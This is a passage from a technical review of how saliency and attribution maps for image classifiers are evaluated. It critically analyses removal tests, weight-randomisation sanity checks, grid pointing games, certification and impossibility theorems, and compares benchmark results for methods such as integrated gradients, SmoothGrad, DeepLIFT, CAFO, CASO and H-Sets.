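Faithfulness correlation tests the sizes of the credits as well as their order. One replaces a random group of pixels with a fill and records the sum of their credits and the fall in the output. After repeating this for many groups of the same size, one computes the correlation between the two quantities. Ancona and colleagues proposed a similar test, sensitivity-n, which repeats the calculation for different group sizes.

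The four regions in the sparrow example form six possible pairs. For instance, removing the head and wing lowers the output by 0.7, and removing the branch and sky lowers it by 0.1. The table compares three maps, each of which satisfies completeness because its credits sum to 0.8.

| Credits for head, wing, branch, sky | Deletion score | Faithfulness correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
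| 0.3, 0.25, 0.2, 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.86 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0 | 0.28 | 0.36 |

The first two maps rank the regions in the same order, so they get the same deletion score. The second has a lower correlation because its credit is too low for the head and too high for the branch. But the correlation doesn't test completeness, since it stays the same if every credit is doubled or increased by the same amount.

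The measure works less well for single pixels in a photograph. Large random groups of pixels contain much the same mixture of object and background, so their credit totals hardly vary, and the changes in output may mostly reflect damage to the image. Groups of neighbouring pixels would vary more. The choice of fill also matters, because a group that already matches the fill appears to contribute nothing.

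### Random controls

A deletion score means little without a random ranking for comparison. In *AgroVisNet*, Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a small network to recognise diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd from photographs. They tested Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++ on 200 images.

| Ranking | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.356 | 0.932 |
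| Grad-CAM++ | 0.340 | 0.925 |
| Random | 0.225 | 0.902 |

Deleting pixels in random order lowered the output faster than deleting them in the order given by either map. Without this random control, a deletion score of 0.356 might have looked good. On insertion, both maps beat the random ranking, but only by 0.02 to 0.03.

Mandal and colleagues attribute the deletion result to the photographs. A leaf fills most of the frame and the signs of disease are spread over it, so removing one compact region leaves plenty of evidence elsewhere. They therefore trust insertion more than deletion for these images.

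That is plausible, but damage to the image could also explain the result. Scattered replacement pixels look rather like noise, and the same network was inaccurate on noisy images. In a separate test with five levels of corruption, its accuracy stayed above 90 per cent up to the fourth level of blur, but fell to 67 per cent at the third level of noise and 20 per cent at the fifth.

The scores for random deletion (0.225) and random insertion (0.902) are also hard to reconcile. Both tests replace a random share of the pixels, so with the same fill they should produce the same kinds of image and almost equal average scores. The paper describes a blurred fill, but deletion seems to have used something harsher, perhaps black. If so, the two tests differ in the kind of damage as well as the order of removal.

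The choice of random control also matters. In Song and colleagues' test, removing a random rectangle did far more harm than removing scattered pixels, so a map could beat one control and lose to the other. A fairer control would make holes of the same shape and size as the map does, for example by using the map of a different photograph.

### Fill, order and model

Later studies also find that the details of the test affect the result. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, reports that ROAR and most tests without retraining rank methods inconsistently when the removal order is reversed. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that deletion and insertion rankings are highly sensitive to the fill.

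Schinagl and colleagues give separate scores for three fills on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. These are the results for integrated gradients on a vision transformer:

| Fill | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.156 | 0.506 |
| Average colour | 0.175 | 0.543 |
| Blurred photograph | 0.227 | 0.614 |

Both scores rise with a blurred fill, probably because a blurred photograph still contains some evidence. Switching from black to blur raises the deletion score by 0.071. With a black fill, the gap between integrated gradients and the best of the seven other existing methods is only half that much. Scores from papers that use different fills are therefore not comparable.

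The ranking was much more stable than the scores. Among the eight existing methods, switching from black to blur swapped one neighbouring pair in the deletion ranking and left the insertion ranking unchanged. This doesn't refute *Back to the Baseline*, because the effect of the switch may depend on which methods are compared. It is likely to be larger for versions of integrated gradients that differ only in their baselines, like those Sturmfels and colleagues compared.

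Changing the model had a larger effect. Schinagl and colleagues repeated the test on a transformer that divides the image into patches 32 pixels wide instead of 16. Averaged over the three fills, integrated gradients moved from seventh to third of the eight methods on deletion, and from seventh to fifth on insertion. A ranking from one network may therefore not hold for another, even a similar one.

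Schinagl and colleagues trained a second network directly on the test, to produce maps with low deletion scores and high insertion scores. During training they ranked square regions instead of single pixels, because they expected the network would otherwise exploit fine artefacts that fool the classifier. This is the unnatural-image objection again, because a map can score well by finding pixels whose replacement confuses the classifier, whether or not those pixels were evidence in the original photograph. The deletion curve looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires a test in which the experimenter already knows which pixels the classifier uses.

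## What do tests with known answers and scrambled models show?

When a removal test lowers the model's output, it can be hard to tell whether the cause is lost evidence or damage to the image. Other tests leave the photograph unchanged. One kind scrambles the network. If the map stays the same afterwards, it can't depend on what the network had learned. Another kind arranges the network so that some pixels cannot affect the output, then checks whether the map still marks them as important.

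### Scrambling the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working towards the pixels. For Inception v3, an ImageNet network, this took 17 stages. At each stage they computed a new map and compared it with the original. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 per cent of the training images, then compared their maps with those of networks trained on the true labels.

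The plain gradient's maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided back-propagation, which also sets negative slopes to zero at every ReLU on the way back, gave almost the same map however much of the network was random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge filter, which doesn't use a network.

The result for integrated gradients depends on whether the comparison keeps the signs of the credits. With signs, the rank correlation between the original model's map and the scrambled model's map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The maps stayed similar when compared by absolute value, and the bird in the picture was still visible after several stages of randomization. Gradient times input behaved the same way.

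Both methods multiply slopes by pixel values, so the photograph is visible in their maps even when the slopes are meaningless. Suppose a fifth of the pixels in an image are white and the rest are black, and two linear classifiers have unrelated Gaussian weights. The expected correlation between their plain gradient maps is zero, whether or not we take absolute values. With a black baseline, the expected correlation between their integrated-gradients maps is also zero if we keep the signs, but about 0.58 if we take absolute values, because both maps are zero wherever the image is black.

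Sundararajan and Taly replied that integrated gradients passes the randomization test if the attributions keep their signs, as Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) recount in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. This defense doesn't extend to the images usually shown, because they display absolute values. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) adds that integrated gradients can fail the test on images without acting as an edge detector. In the example above, it would highlight the whole white area, not just the outline.

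Convolutional networks can produce edges in gradient maps for another reason. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single convolutional layer, where each pixel's slope depends only on which nearby ReLUs are active. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge, so edges appear in the map even when the weights are random.

### Noise passes the test too

Researchers soon began to rank methods by how much their maps changed when the network was scrambled. Binder and colleagues object because these rankings disagree with removal tests. Guided back-propagation did poorly when they scrambled the network. But when they took 1,000 ImageNet photographs and replaced the patches each method credited most with blurred ones, guided back-propagation clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. So did several versions of layer-wise relevance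 propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the layers and divides it among the inputs to each unit.

They trace part of the disagreement to the structural similarity index, a common measure of how alike two images are. For two patches with the same mean and variance, the index roughly equals their correlation. Suppose scrambling the weights leaves a method's map unchanged except for random speckle, which is new each time and has as much variance as the rest of the map. The index then drops from 1 to about 0.5, so the method looks sensitive to the weights. Binder and colleagues prove that pure noise gets close to the best possible score. Gradient maps of ReLU networks are speckled, so the measure is biased towards them.

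The order of scrambling is also a problem. If the lower layers don't respond to the grass in a photograph, the layers above can't use it, whether they are trained or random, so a faithful map should leave the grass blank in both cases. Strong activations in the lower layers also tend to stay influential under random weights. Binder and colleagues prove that when two groups have the same number of activations and one is at least ten times as strong as the other, the weaker group has at most about a 3 per cent chance of contributing more.

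Skip connections preserve even more of the original network. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a 34-layer network, its logits remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so a large change in a map would have suggested that the map was unfaithful. They conclude that the test can show whether scrambling affects a map at all, but can't rank the methods that pass.

The choice of images matters as well. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes a modified test that combines several objects, or parts of objects, in one image, so that maps for trained and random networks should highlight visibly different places. Guided back-propagation passes this version. (The paper lists the plain gradient among the methods that failed the original test, but Adebayo and colleagues reported that it passed.)

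### Two attempts to repair the test

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed two new versions of the scrambling test. The first averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing maps, and scrambles the network from the bottom up. Averaging reduced the speckle in the maps, and those of gradient methods then changed less under scrambling. The largest gap between methods shrank only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. Noise therefore explains some of the gradient's advantage in the original test, but the remaining gap must have other causes.

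The second version scrambles the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the map becomes. It sorts the credits into B bins by size and computes the entropy

ξ = −Σ_b q_b log q_b

where q_b is the share of pixels in bin b. The score is the relative increase in ξ after scrambling. This avoids the similarity index, but it also ignores where the credits are. A map that moved all its credit from the bird to the sky without changing the set of values would score zero, as if nothing had happened.

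In this version, guided back-propagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 result. No method was consistently best, and in some settings random credits ranked above Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP. Hedström and colleagues also evaluated the tests themselves, by checking whether scores stayed stable under small disturbances and changed under large ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69, and the new ones between 0.53 and 0.74.

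Hedström and colleagues found that all the methods they tried, including integrated gradients and guided back-propagation, changed to some degree when the network was scrambled. They therefore conclude that every method passes if the test is treated as yes-or-no. Such a test is easy to pass, since fresh random numbers would pass too. The original version is still in use. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) scrambles the network from the top and reports absolute rank correlations.

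Neither Adebayo et al. nor Hedström et al. tested CASO or CAFO. Without its sparsity penalty, CAFO gives the loss gradient, so it would probably behave much like the plain gradient.

### Grids in which some cells cannot matter

Scrambling tests can show that a map depends on the network, but not that it credits the right pixels. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, used an existing test called the grid pointing game to get closer to a known answer. They arranged four ImageNet photographs of different classes in a two-by-two grid, using only photographs that the network classified with at least 99 per cent confidence. The score is the share of positive credit that falls in the cell showing the class being explained. A map that spread credit evenly would score 25 per cent.

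When Rao and colleagues computed the maps at the pixels, the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients all did poorly. Positive credit was almost as likely to fall outside the correct cell as inside it. This is weaker evidence against the plain gradient than it seems, because changing any cell to look more like a gazelle would raise the gazelle logit, so there is no reason to expect sensitivity only in the gazelle's cell.

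Integrated gradients is meant to measure contribution, so a poor score is harder to excuse. But the score ignores negative credit. Suppose the correct cell has credits of +5 and −3, and another cell has +4 and −5. The correct cell's net contribution is +2 and the other's is −1, yet the correct cell gets only 56 per cent of the positive credit. Adding neighbouring credits before discarding negative totals raises its share to 100 per cent.

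Blurring the map has a similar effect. On VGG11, an 11-layer network, integrated gradients with a very wide blur beat Grad-CAM, which was used to explain only the last part of the network. Blurring also helped integrated gradients on ResNet18, an 18-layer network with skip connections. It helped gradient times input on VGG11, but not on ResNet18 or a version of VGG11 with batch normalisation, which recentres the activations between layers. Rao and colleagues suggest that recentring makes the signs of the products of gradient and input close to random, so blurring can't separate evidence for the class from evidence against it.

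The grid test still doesn't have a fully known answer, because all four photographs can affect each logit. If two cells contain different breeds of dog, the network may use one dog as evidence for the other's breed. Rao and colleagues therefore created DiFull, short for "fully disconnected". It passes each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gives each its own classification head, so the other three cannot affect its score. They also put the same class in opposite corners, to detect methods that highlight anything resembling the class.

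| Method | Ordinary grid, at the pixels | Ordinary grid, at the last spatial layer | DiFull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Poor | Very good, close to Grad-CAM | Nearly perfect at every layer |
| Gradient times input | Poor | Very good, close to Grad-CAM | Nearly perfect at every layer |
| Plain gradient | Poor | Better than at the pixels | Nearly perfect at every layer |
| Grad-CAM | Poor | Very good | Credits both corners with the repeated class |

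The gradient methods get near-perfect results on DiFull because a pixel with no connection to the output has a slope of exactly zero, both at the image and all along the path. The small errors at deeper layers come from enlarging the map to the size of the image. DiFull can reveal when a method credits pixels that can't affect the output, as Grad-CAM does because it averages gradients over the whole grid. It doesn't test whether a method credits the right pixels among those that are connected.

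For the last-layer results, Rao and colleagues treated the earlier layers as preprocessing and explained only the rest of the network. Integrated gradients then assigns credit to positions in a coarse grid of features, each of which summarises a large area of the photograph. Grad-CAM also works on such a grid, so much of its apparent advantage over pixel-level gradients comes from having an easier task.

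### Certified pixels

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, asked which parts of a map are sure to survive a small change to the image. Their procedure works with any attribution method:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image 100 times, and compute a map for each copy.
2. In each map, mark the most credited K per cent of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant.
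3. Certify a pixel if it gets the same mark with a probability above a threshold τ, allowing for sampling error. Otherwise, leave it undecided.

A theorem guarantees that the certified marks stay the same under any change to the image with a Euclidean distance, taken over all the pixel values, smaller than R = σΦ⁻¹(τ), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative Gaussian distribution. With σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, R is about 0.10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the guarantee covers a change of up to about 0.10 to a single value, or about 0.00026 to each of the 150,528 values.

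The guarantee applies to the majority vote over noisy copies, not to the original map. It also concerns stability rather than faithfulness, so a method that always credited the centre of the image would have every pixel certified, regardless of the network.

Anani and colleagues compared 12 methods on 100 ImageNet photographs. At the input layer of ResNet-18, the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients had almost no certified pixels. Erratic slopes are a more likely cause than the researchers' explanation, which is that the last two methods use pixel values. That explanation can't be complete, because the plain gradient doesn't use pixel values and did just as badly. LRP and RISE had the highest rates at the input layer. RISE hides random parts of the image and credits the parts that are visible when the output is high.

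In a version of the grid test that counts only pixels certified as important, the plain gradient had the best localisation of all the backpropagation methods at the input pixels. Few of the pixels it marked as important were stable, but those few tended to be in the right cell. At the last layer, the gradient had a high certification rate, but its map was an almost constant grid pattern and its localisation was no better than chance. Anani and colleagues judge that RISE and LRP offer the best balance of stability, localisation and deletion scores.

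### Maps for the most and least likely class

A map that explains "corgi" should presumably differ from one that explains "black widow spider". Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) tested this in *There and Back Again* on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per class. For each photograph, they computed the rank correlation between the maps for the classes the network rated most and least likely. They argue that the correlation should be close to zero, because the least likely class isn't in the picture and its map should be uninformative.

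For guided back-propagation, the correlation was close to 1 at every layer tested, so the maps were nearly the same whichever class they were supposed to explain. Methods that add up signed values across channels, including one version of the gradient, had negative correlations. Rebuffi and colleagues interpret these as a sign that the network has learned to treat evidence for one class as evidence against the other. They did not test integrated gradients.

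Correct maps for two classes do not always have a correlation of zero, however. With a two-class softmax, the loss gradients for the two classes point in opposite directions, so their correlation is −1 if signs are kept and 1 if they are dropped. Noise also gives a correlation of zero, so this test has the same weakness as the similarity index.

To make maps more specific to a class, Rebuffi and colleagues adjust the network before computing the map. They take one small training step that lowers the loss for the class in question. To see why this brings in second derivatives, let θ stand for the network's weights and ℓ for the loss. After a training step of size ε, the loss is approximately

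ℓ(θ − ε∇ℓ) ≈ ℓ(θ) − ε|∇ℓ|²

Differentiating with respect to θ gives

∇ℓ − 2εH∇ℓ ≈ ∇ℓ(θ − 2ε∇ℓ)

where H is the Hessian with respect to the weights. The right-hand side is an ordinary gradient, computed after a step of size 2ε. The method therefore never computes H and needs only one more forward and backward pass than the usual map.

This Hessian is taken with respect to the weights, not the pixels as in CASO. Even a ReLU network's logit generally curves as the weights change, because weights in successive layers multiply one another. The experiment therefore can't show whether using pixel curvature makes a map more faithful.

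With ε = 0.001, the extra step brought the correlations closer to zero for nearly all methods, and the map for the least likely class looked more random. The size of the step may explain much of this. At a confidence of 0.99, the entries of p − y, the loss gradient with respect to the logits, are about a hundred times larger for the least likely class than for the most likely one. The step therefore changes the network much more before the least likely class's map is computed. Rebuffi and colleagues intended the step to make that map less informative, but lower correlations don't show that the map for the predicted class has become more faithful.

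### Why a complete map can leave the local behaviour open

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked what anyone can infer about a model from its attributions alone, whereas the tests described so far compare maps from particular networks. Their main theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness and a form of linearity, including integrated gradients and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values.

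Two models with one input each illustrate the idea. The baseline is 0 and the input is 1. Model A outputs x. Model B's output rises to 1.2 at x = 0.8, then falls with a slope of −1.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Output at the baseline, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output at 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Output at the input, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output at 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Integrated-gradients credit | 1 | 1 |
| Slope at the input | 1 | −1 |

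With a single input, completeness forces the credit to equal the difference between the model's outputs at the input and the baseline, which is 1 for both models. This credit alone doesn't show whether increasing the input would raise or lower the output, but the plain gradient does, so it distinguishes the two models. Two models can also behave identically near the input but get different credits because their outputs differ at the baseline.

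The theorem extends this to many inputs. A user wants to decide between two possible ways in which the output might respond as one feature varies within a distance δ of its current value. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously over a range wider than δ on both sides, and the baseline gives some weight to values in that range but more than δ away.
- The model class includes functions that behave in either of the two ways near the input and are made of two linear pieces elsewhere. Reasonably large ReLU networks meet this condition.
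- The attribution method is complete. If the output is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature's credit depends only on its own function and baseline.

For every rule that the user might apply to the credits, the theorem then gives

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here, specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer over all models that behave in the first way, and sensitivity is the lowest over all models that behave in the second. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which reaches the limit. The proof constructs two models, one of each kind, that receive the same credit.

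The last assumption is weaker than the linearity axiom for integrated gradients. Any method that adds up slopes along a path from a fixed baseline satisfies it. When the output is a sum of separate functions, one per pixel, a pixel's credit is its function's value at the image minus its value at the baseline, whatever the path. The theorem therefore covers Guided IG and the spectral path too, so choosing a better path doesn't avoid the problem. CAFO and CASO are not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, but that isn't evidence that they do better.

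Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to three questions:

- Does the output respond to small changes in this feature?
- Would increasing the feature raise the output more than decreasing it?
- Does the model ignore a feature that ought to be irrelevant, such as a watermark on an X-ray?

People do use attributions this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers studying clinical trials who took credits near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

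For the first question, they also prove that the plain gradient always gives the right answer if the changes are small enough. As printed, the result uses one size of change for every model. This can't work for a broad class of models, because a function may be flat at the image itself and steep a tiny distance away, as in the constructions of Srinivas and Fleuret and of Günther and colleagues. The result holds if "small enough" can depend on the model.

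*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit. When features are strongly correlated, as neighbouring pixels usually are, equally good models may rely on different features. A complete ranking of the features then can't be both faithful to each model and stable across models. This matters when someone retrains a classifier and expects the same map, but it doesn't rule out a faithful map of one particular network.

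### How much does the theorem matter in practice?

A defender of integrated gradients could argue that it measures contribution, not local sensitivity, and that its credit of 1 in the example above is correct for both models. This is a good reply to the claim that the method is worthless, but it doesn't help users who read positive credit as "more of this would raise the score" or zero credit as "the model ignores this".

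The theorem describes the worst case, and training may never produce such awkward pairs of models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also give an average-case result for the curves axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a Gaussian distribution. At x = 1 and for a suitable baseline, any complete and linear attribution differs in sign from the slope between 25 and 50 per cent of the time.

They also ran experiments on eight datasets, training ten networks on each and testing 20 examples per network. To find the true answers, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range in either direction. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing at both the direction of change and whether the model was sensitive to the feature. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad could do better on simple tabular data. On images, every method, including the plain gradient, was close to guessing.

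The image result therefore doesn't favour the gradient over integrated gradients. It may partly reflect using single pixels as features, since one pixel usually has very little effect on the output, and the output's slope with respect to that pixel can change erratically over a range that wide. Questions about a watermark or a bird's head concern many pixels at once. The theorem also extends to groups of features, but the experiments didn't test groups.

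Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question first, then running the model on altered inputs to answer it. To find out whether a classifier uses a watermark, a researcher can change the watermark in several ways and record the output each time. Their experiments used 20 altered copies per feature, which takes no more runs of the network than a quick integrated-gradients map. Testing each colour value of every pixel in a photograph this way would take about three million runs, so the method is practical only once someone has a region in mind.

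## Which method scores best, and at what cost?

No single study seems to have scored plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, CAFO and CASO on the same images, but three studies from 2026 together make most of the relevant comparisons. Mehrotra tests CAFO, CASO and integrated gradients, *Playing the Network Backward* tests the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, and Schinagl and colleagues test integrated gradients against methods for vision transformers. Each study also introduces its own method and finds that it does well. The results for older methods are more neutral evidence, because none of these researchers had a stake in which of those methods did best.

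### CAFO and CASO get the same scores

Mehrotra used four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and the same four designs trained on 200 bird species. The ROAD scores below are averages over 1,000 correctly classified images, and higher is better.

| Images and network | CAFO | CASO | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT | H-Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
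| ImageNet, ResNet101 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet121 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV3 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Birds, VGG16 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Birds, ResNet101 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Birds, DenseNet121 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Birds, MobileNetV3 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

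CAFO and CASO have the same average ROAD score to two decimals in all eight rows, so using the Hessian does not visibly improve the score for correctly classified images at these settings.

This is much weaker evidence that curvature never matters. Correct predictions tend to be confident, and at high confidence the two maps should be nearly the same anyway. Mehrotra doesn't report the confidence levels or split the results by them. If the Hessian helps on images where several classes have similar probabilities, such images may be too rare in this sample to change the average.

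The tie is also surprisingly exact. The standard deviations over five runs are mostly about 0.01, so even two equally good methods would match to two decimals only about half the time in each row if their runs were independent. Eight matches would then be very unlikely. Perhaps both methods used the same images and random noise in each run, or ranked the most important pixels almost identically.

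The maps were not identical, however. Mehrotra measured how concentrated each map was with the Gini index, which is 0 when every pixel has the same credit and close to 1 when a few pixels have nearly all of it. CAFO and CASO differed by only 0.01 on the ImageNet networks, but on the bird images with VGG16, CAFO scored 0.64 and CASO scored 0.49, both with wide spreads.

Both methods also use a sparsity penalty. This can hide a difference between them, because the program presumably breaks ties among zero-credit pixels the same way for both maps.

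It's unclear how strong the penalty was. A map's Gini index is at least as large as the share of its values that are zero. Singla and colleagues' published rule sets at least three quarters of the values to zero, so the index should be 0.75 or more. On the bird images it was between 0.48 and 0.64 for both methods, which suggests that the penalty was weaker there than under the published rule. A test with no penalty would show the effect of the Hessian more clearly.

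### Integrated gradients against the plain gradient

Integrated gradients beats CAFO and CASO in seven of the eight rows. Its lead is 0.01 to 0.05 on three ImageNet networks and 0.09 to 0.20 on the bird images. It loses on ImageNet with MobileNetV3, scoring 0.06 against 0.26. That result pulls its ImageNet average down to 0.18, below CAFO's average of just over 0.20.

Mehrotra doesn't explain the failure. Integrated gradients scored 0.56 on the birds with the same network design, so it can work on MobileNetV3. DeepLIFT, which also compares the image with a reference, scored 0.35 on the ImageNet version, so using a reference is probably not the problem in itself.

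CAFO differs from the plain gradient by its sparsity penalty, and it explains the loss, so these scores don't settle how integrated gradients compares with a plain logit gradient. *Playing the Network Backward* compares the two directly on 565 images from 50 ImageNet classes, with an outline of the object in each image. It has eight measures, all of which ignore the signs of the credits, and four of them appear in the table:

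- Credit on object is the share of the credit that falls inside the outline.
- Pixel removal is the class's average logit while the test replaces the most credited 20 per cent of the pixels with the average colour.
- Patch removal is the average logit while the test removes patches 39 pixels wide, in order of their total credit.
- Change under noise is the average change in the map, relative to its size, when the researchers add random noise to the image.

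Higher is better for the first measure and lower is better for the other three.

| Network and method | Credit on object | Pixel removal | Patch removal | Change under noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, plain gradient | 0.41 | 8.08 | 6.03 | 0.92 |
| ViT-B/16, SmoothGrad | 0.52 | 7.02 | 5.03 | 0.47 |
| ViT-B/16, integrated gradients | 0.46 | 7.93 | 5.71 | 0.83 |
| VGG-16, plain gradient | 0.52 | 10.96 | 6.47 | 0.95 |
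| VGG-16, SmoothGrad | 0.53 | 9.24 | 5.77 | 0.52 |
| VGG-16, integrated gradients | 0.55 | 11.89 | 6.44 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-50, plain gradient | 0.48 | 5.91 | 5.03 | 1.07 |
| ResNet-50, SmoothGrad | 0.55 | 5.17 | 4.43 | 0.60 |
| ResNet-50, integrated gradients | 0.51 | 5.83 | 4.95 | 0.95 |

Integrated gradients beats the plain gradient in 22 of 24 comparisons across eight measures and three networks. It does clearly worse in the other two, the pixel-removal scores on VGG-16. Many of its wins are small, and not all of them carry over to other photographs. With the same vision transformer on 2,743 test cases from Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday scenes, both methods put 29 per cent of the credit on the object. The plain gradient did slightly better there on pixel removal, scoring 3.17 against 3.21.

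All these results for integrated gradients use a black baseline, which did badly in the experiment with spectral paths, so they may understate what the method can do.

### SmoothGrad and DeepLIFT do well as comparison methods

SmoothGrad's lead over the other two gradient methods is the most consistent result in the three studies. It scores best of the three in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception is the share of credit on the object with VGG-16, where integrated gradients is slightly ahead. SmoothGrad also leads the other two on all six Pascal VOC measures.

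Some of SmoothGrad's advantage comes from the choice of measures. SmoothGrad averages over noisy copies of the image, so adding more noise changes its map less. Averaging also removes isolated specks outside the object, which raises the share of credit inside the outline whether or not the network was using those pixels. But SmoothGrad also scores best on patch removal, which ranks patches by their total credit. Specks should affect these totals less, so this result is better evidence that SmoothGrad ranks regions more accurately.

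DeepLIFT gets less attention than integrated gradients in these papers, but it often does better on ImageNet. In Mehrotra's comparison, it is well ahead on three of the four ImageNet networks and almost level on the fourth. It also does better on the pixel-removal test in *Playing the Network Backward*, where lower is better, with 9.32 against 11.89 on VGG-16 and 5.29 against 5.83 on ResNet-50. The agreement is reassuring because the two groups used different tests and neither had developed DeepLIFT.

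On the bird photographs, integrated gradients beats DeepLIFT on all four networks, the reverse of the ImageNet result. This may be because the bird photographs differ in, for example, the size of the object or how well black represents missing evidence. Someone who used the ImageNet scores to choose a method for the bird classifiers would have chosen the wrong one, at least by this test.

### How the researchers' own methods do

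H-Sets has the highest ROAD score in all eight settings of Mehrotra's main comparison. Two other methods in the comparison also credit groups of pixels. Archipelago works with large segments, while MoXI reveals patches one at a time, always picking the one that raises the model's confidence most. MoXI scores 0.02 to 0.04 below H-Sets on three ImageNet networks and is within 0.01 of it on one of the bird networks.

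On ImageNet, DeepLIFT, whose results are in an appendix, averages 0.36 over the four networks, against 0.34 for H-Sets. It outscores H-Sets on VGG16 and DenseNet121, and LRP is also slightly ahead of H-Sets on VGG16. DeepLIFT's standard deviations are 0.03 to 0.07, so its lead isn't certain, but the results don't support calling H-Sets the most faithful method on ImageNet. On the bird images, H-Sets still scores higher than every method it was compared with.

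Mehrotra also presents sparsity as an advantage of H-Sets, with Gini indices of 0.94 to 0.98 on ImageNet. These high values mostly follow from the set size, which the user chooses. With five sets of 2,000 pixel values each, so much of the map is zero that the index must be at least 0.93 whatever the network does. For sets of 250, 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 values, the minimums are 0.99, 0.97, 0.90 and 0.83, and Mehrotra measured 0.99, 0.97, 0.90 and 0.85. The index therefore reflects how many pixels the user allowed and provides very little evidence about whether the network relies on few pixels.

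*Playing the Network Backward* introduces a modified form of LRP with adjustable settings. With the vision transformer, this method puts 71 per cent of the credit on the object, compared with 64 per cent for the best existing method. The researchers tried 672 settings of their own method on this network but only four of integrated gradients and three of SmoothGrad, so their method had more chances to fit the validation images. They did then test it on separate images, and it also kept its lead on Pascal VOC without further adjustment, so overfitting can't explain the whole result.

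Schinagl and colleagues trained their method, AHA, on the deletion and insertion scores, so it does well on them. On ViT-B/16, its insertion score minus its deletion score is 0.473 without further training on the test image. TIS, an existing method that measures the effect of leaving out groups of patches, gets 0.496. AHA overtakes TIS only after three steps of further training on the image it is explaining, which raise its score to 0.527.

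The researchers also used two tests that AHA had not been trained on. On ROAD, AHA was still the best of four methods, but only slightly ahead of TIS (0.555 against 0.543). On a score that takes into account the size of the credits as well as their order, AHA did worse than MDA, an older method that searches for the best order of patches separately for each image.

### The same maps in a different order

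Some rankings reverse when only the removal test changes and the maps, images and network stay the same. With ResNet-50, *Playing the Network Backward* finds that Grad-CAM is worse than the plain gradient at pixel removal (6.15 against 5.91) but much better at patch removal (4.34 against 5.03). The same reversal occurs with VGG-16. Pixel removal leaves differently shaped holes for the two maps, whereas patch removal always leaves holes of the same shape. Some of the plain gradient's success at pixel removal may therefore come from the shape of its holes rather than from finding the right evidence.

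Settings that put more credit on the object can also worsen the removal score. When the researchers tuned their own method to locate objects, its pixel-removal score on the vision transformer was 7.48, worse than SmoothGrad's 7.02. When they tuned it on removal tests instead, the score improved to 6.78, but the share of credit on the object fell from 71 to 55 per cent. Both tests may still be sound, because the classifier may be using the background.

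Schinagl and colleagues provide another example, using ViT-B/16 on 50,000 ImageNet images. In one test, they rescale a map to run from 0 to 1, multiply the image by it and record how much of its probability the predicted class loses. The table compares this loss with the difference between insertion and deletion for five of the eight existing methods. ViT-CX, like TIS, measures the effect of hiding parts of the image.

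| Method | Insertion minus deletion (higher is better) | Probability lost (lower is better) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIS | 0.496 | 11% | 1.17 |
| MDA | 0.456 | 49% | 13.65 |
| ViT-CX | 0.396 | 13% | 0.86 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.369 | 23% | 0.25 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.212 | 84% | 0.01 |

TIS scores best of the eight methods on both measures, and Grad-CAM scores worst. The order of the other six changes a lot between the measures. MDA drops from second to seventh, while ViT-CX rises from sixth to second and integrated gradients from seventh to fourth. The masking test favours maps that spread credit widely. A map that gave every pixel full credit would leave the image unchanged and incur no penalty, even though it wouldn't explain anything.

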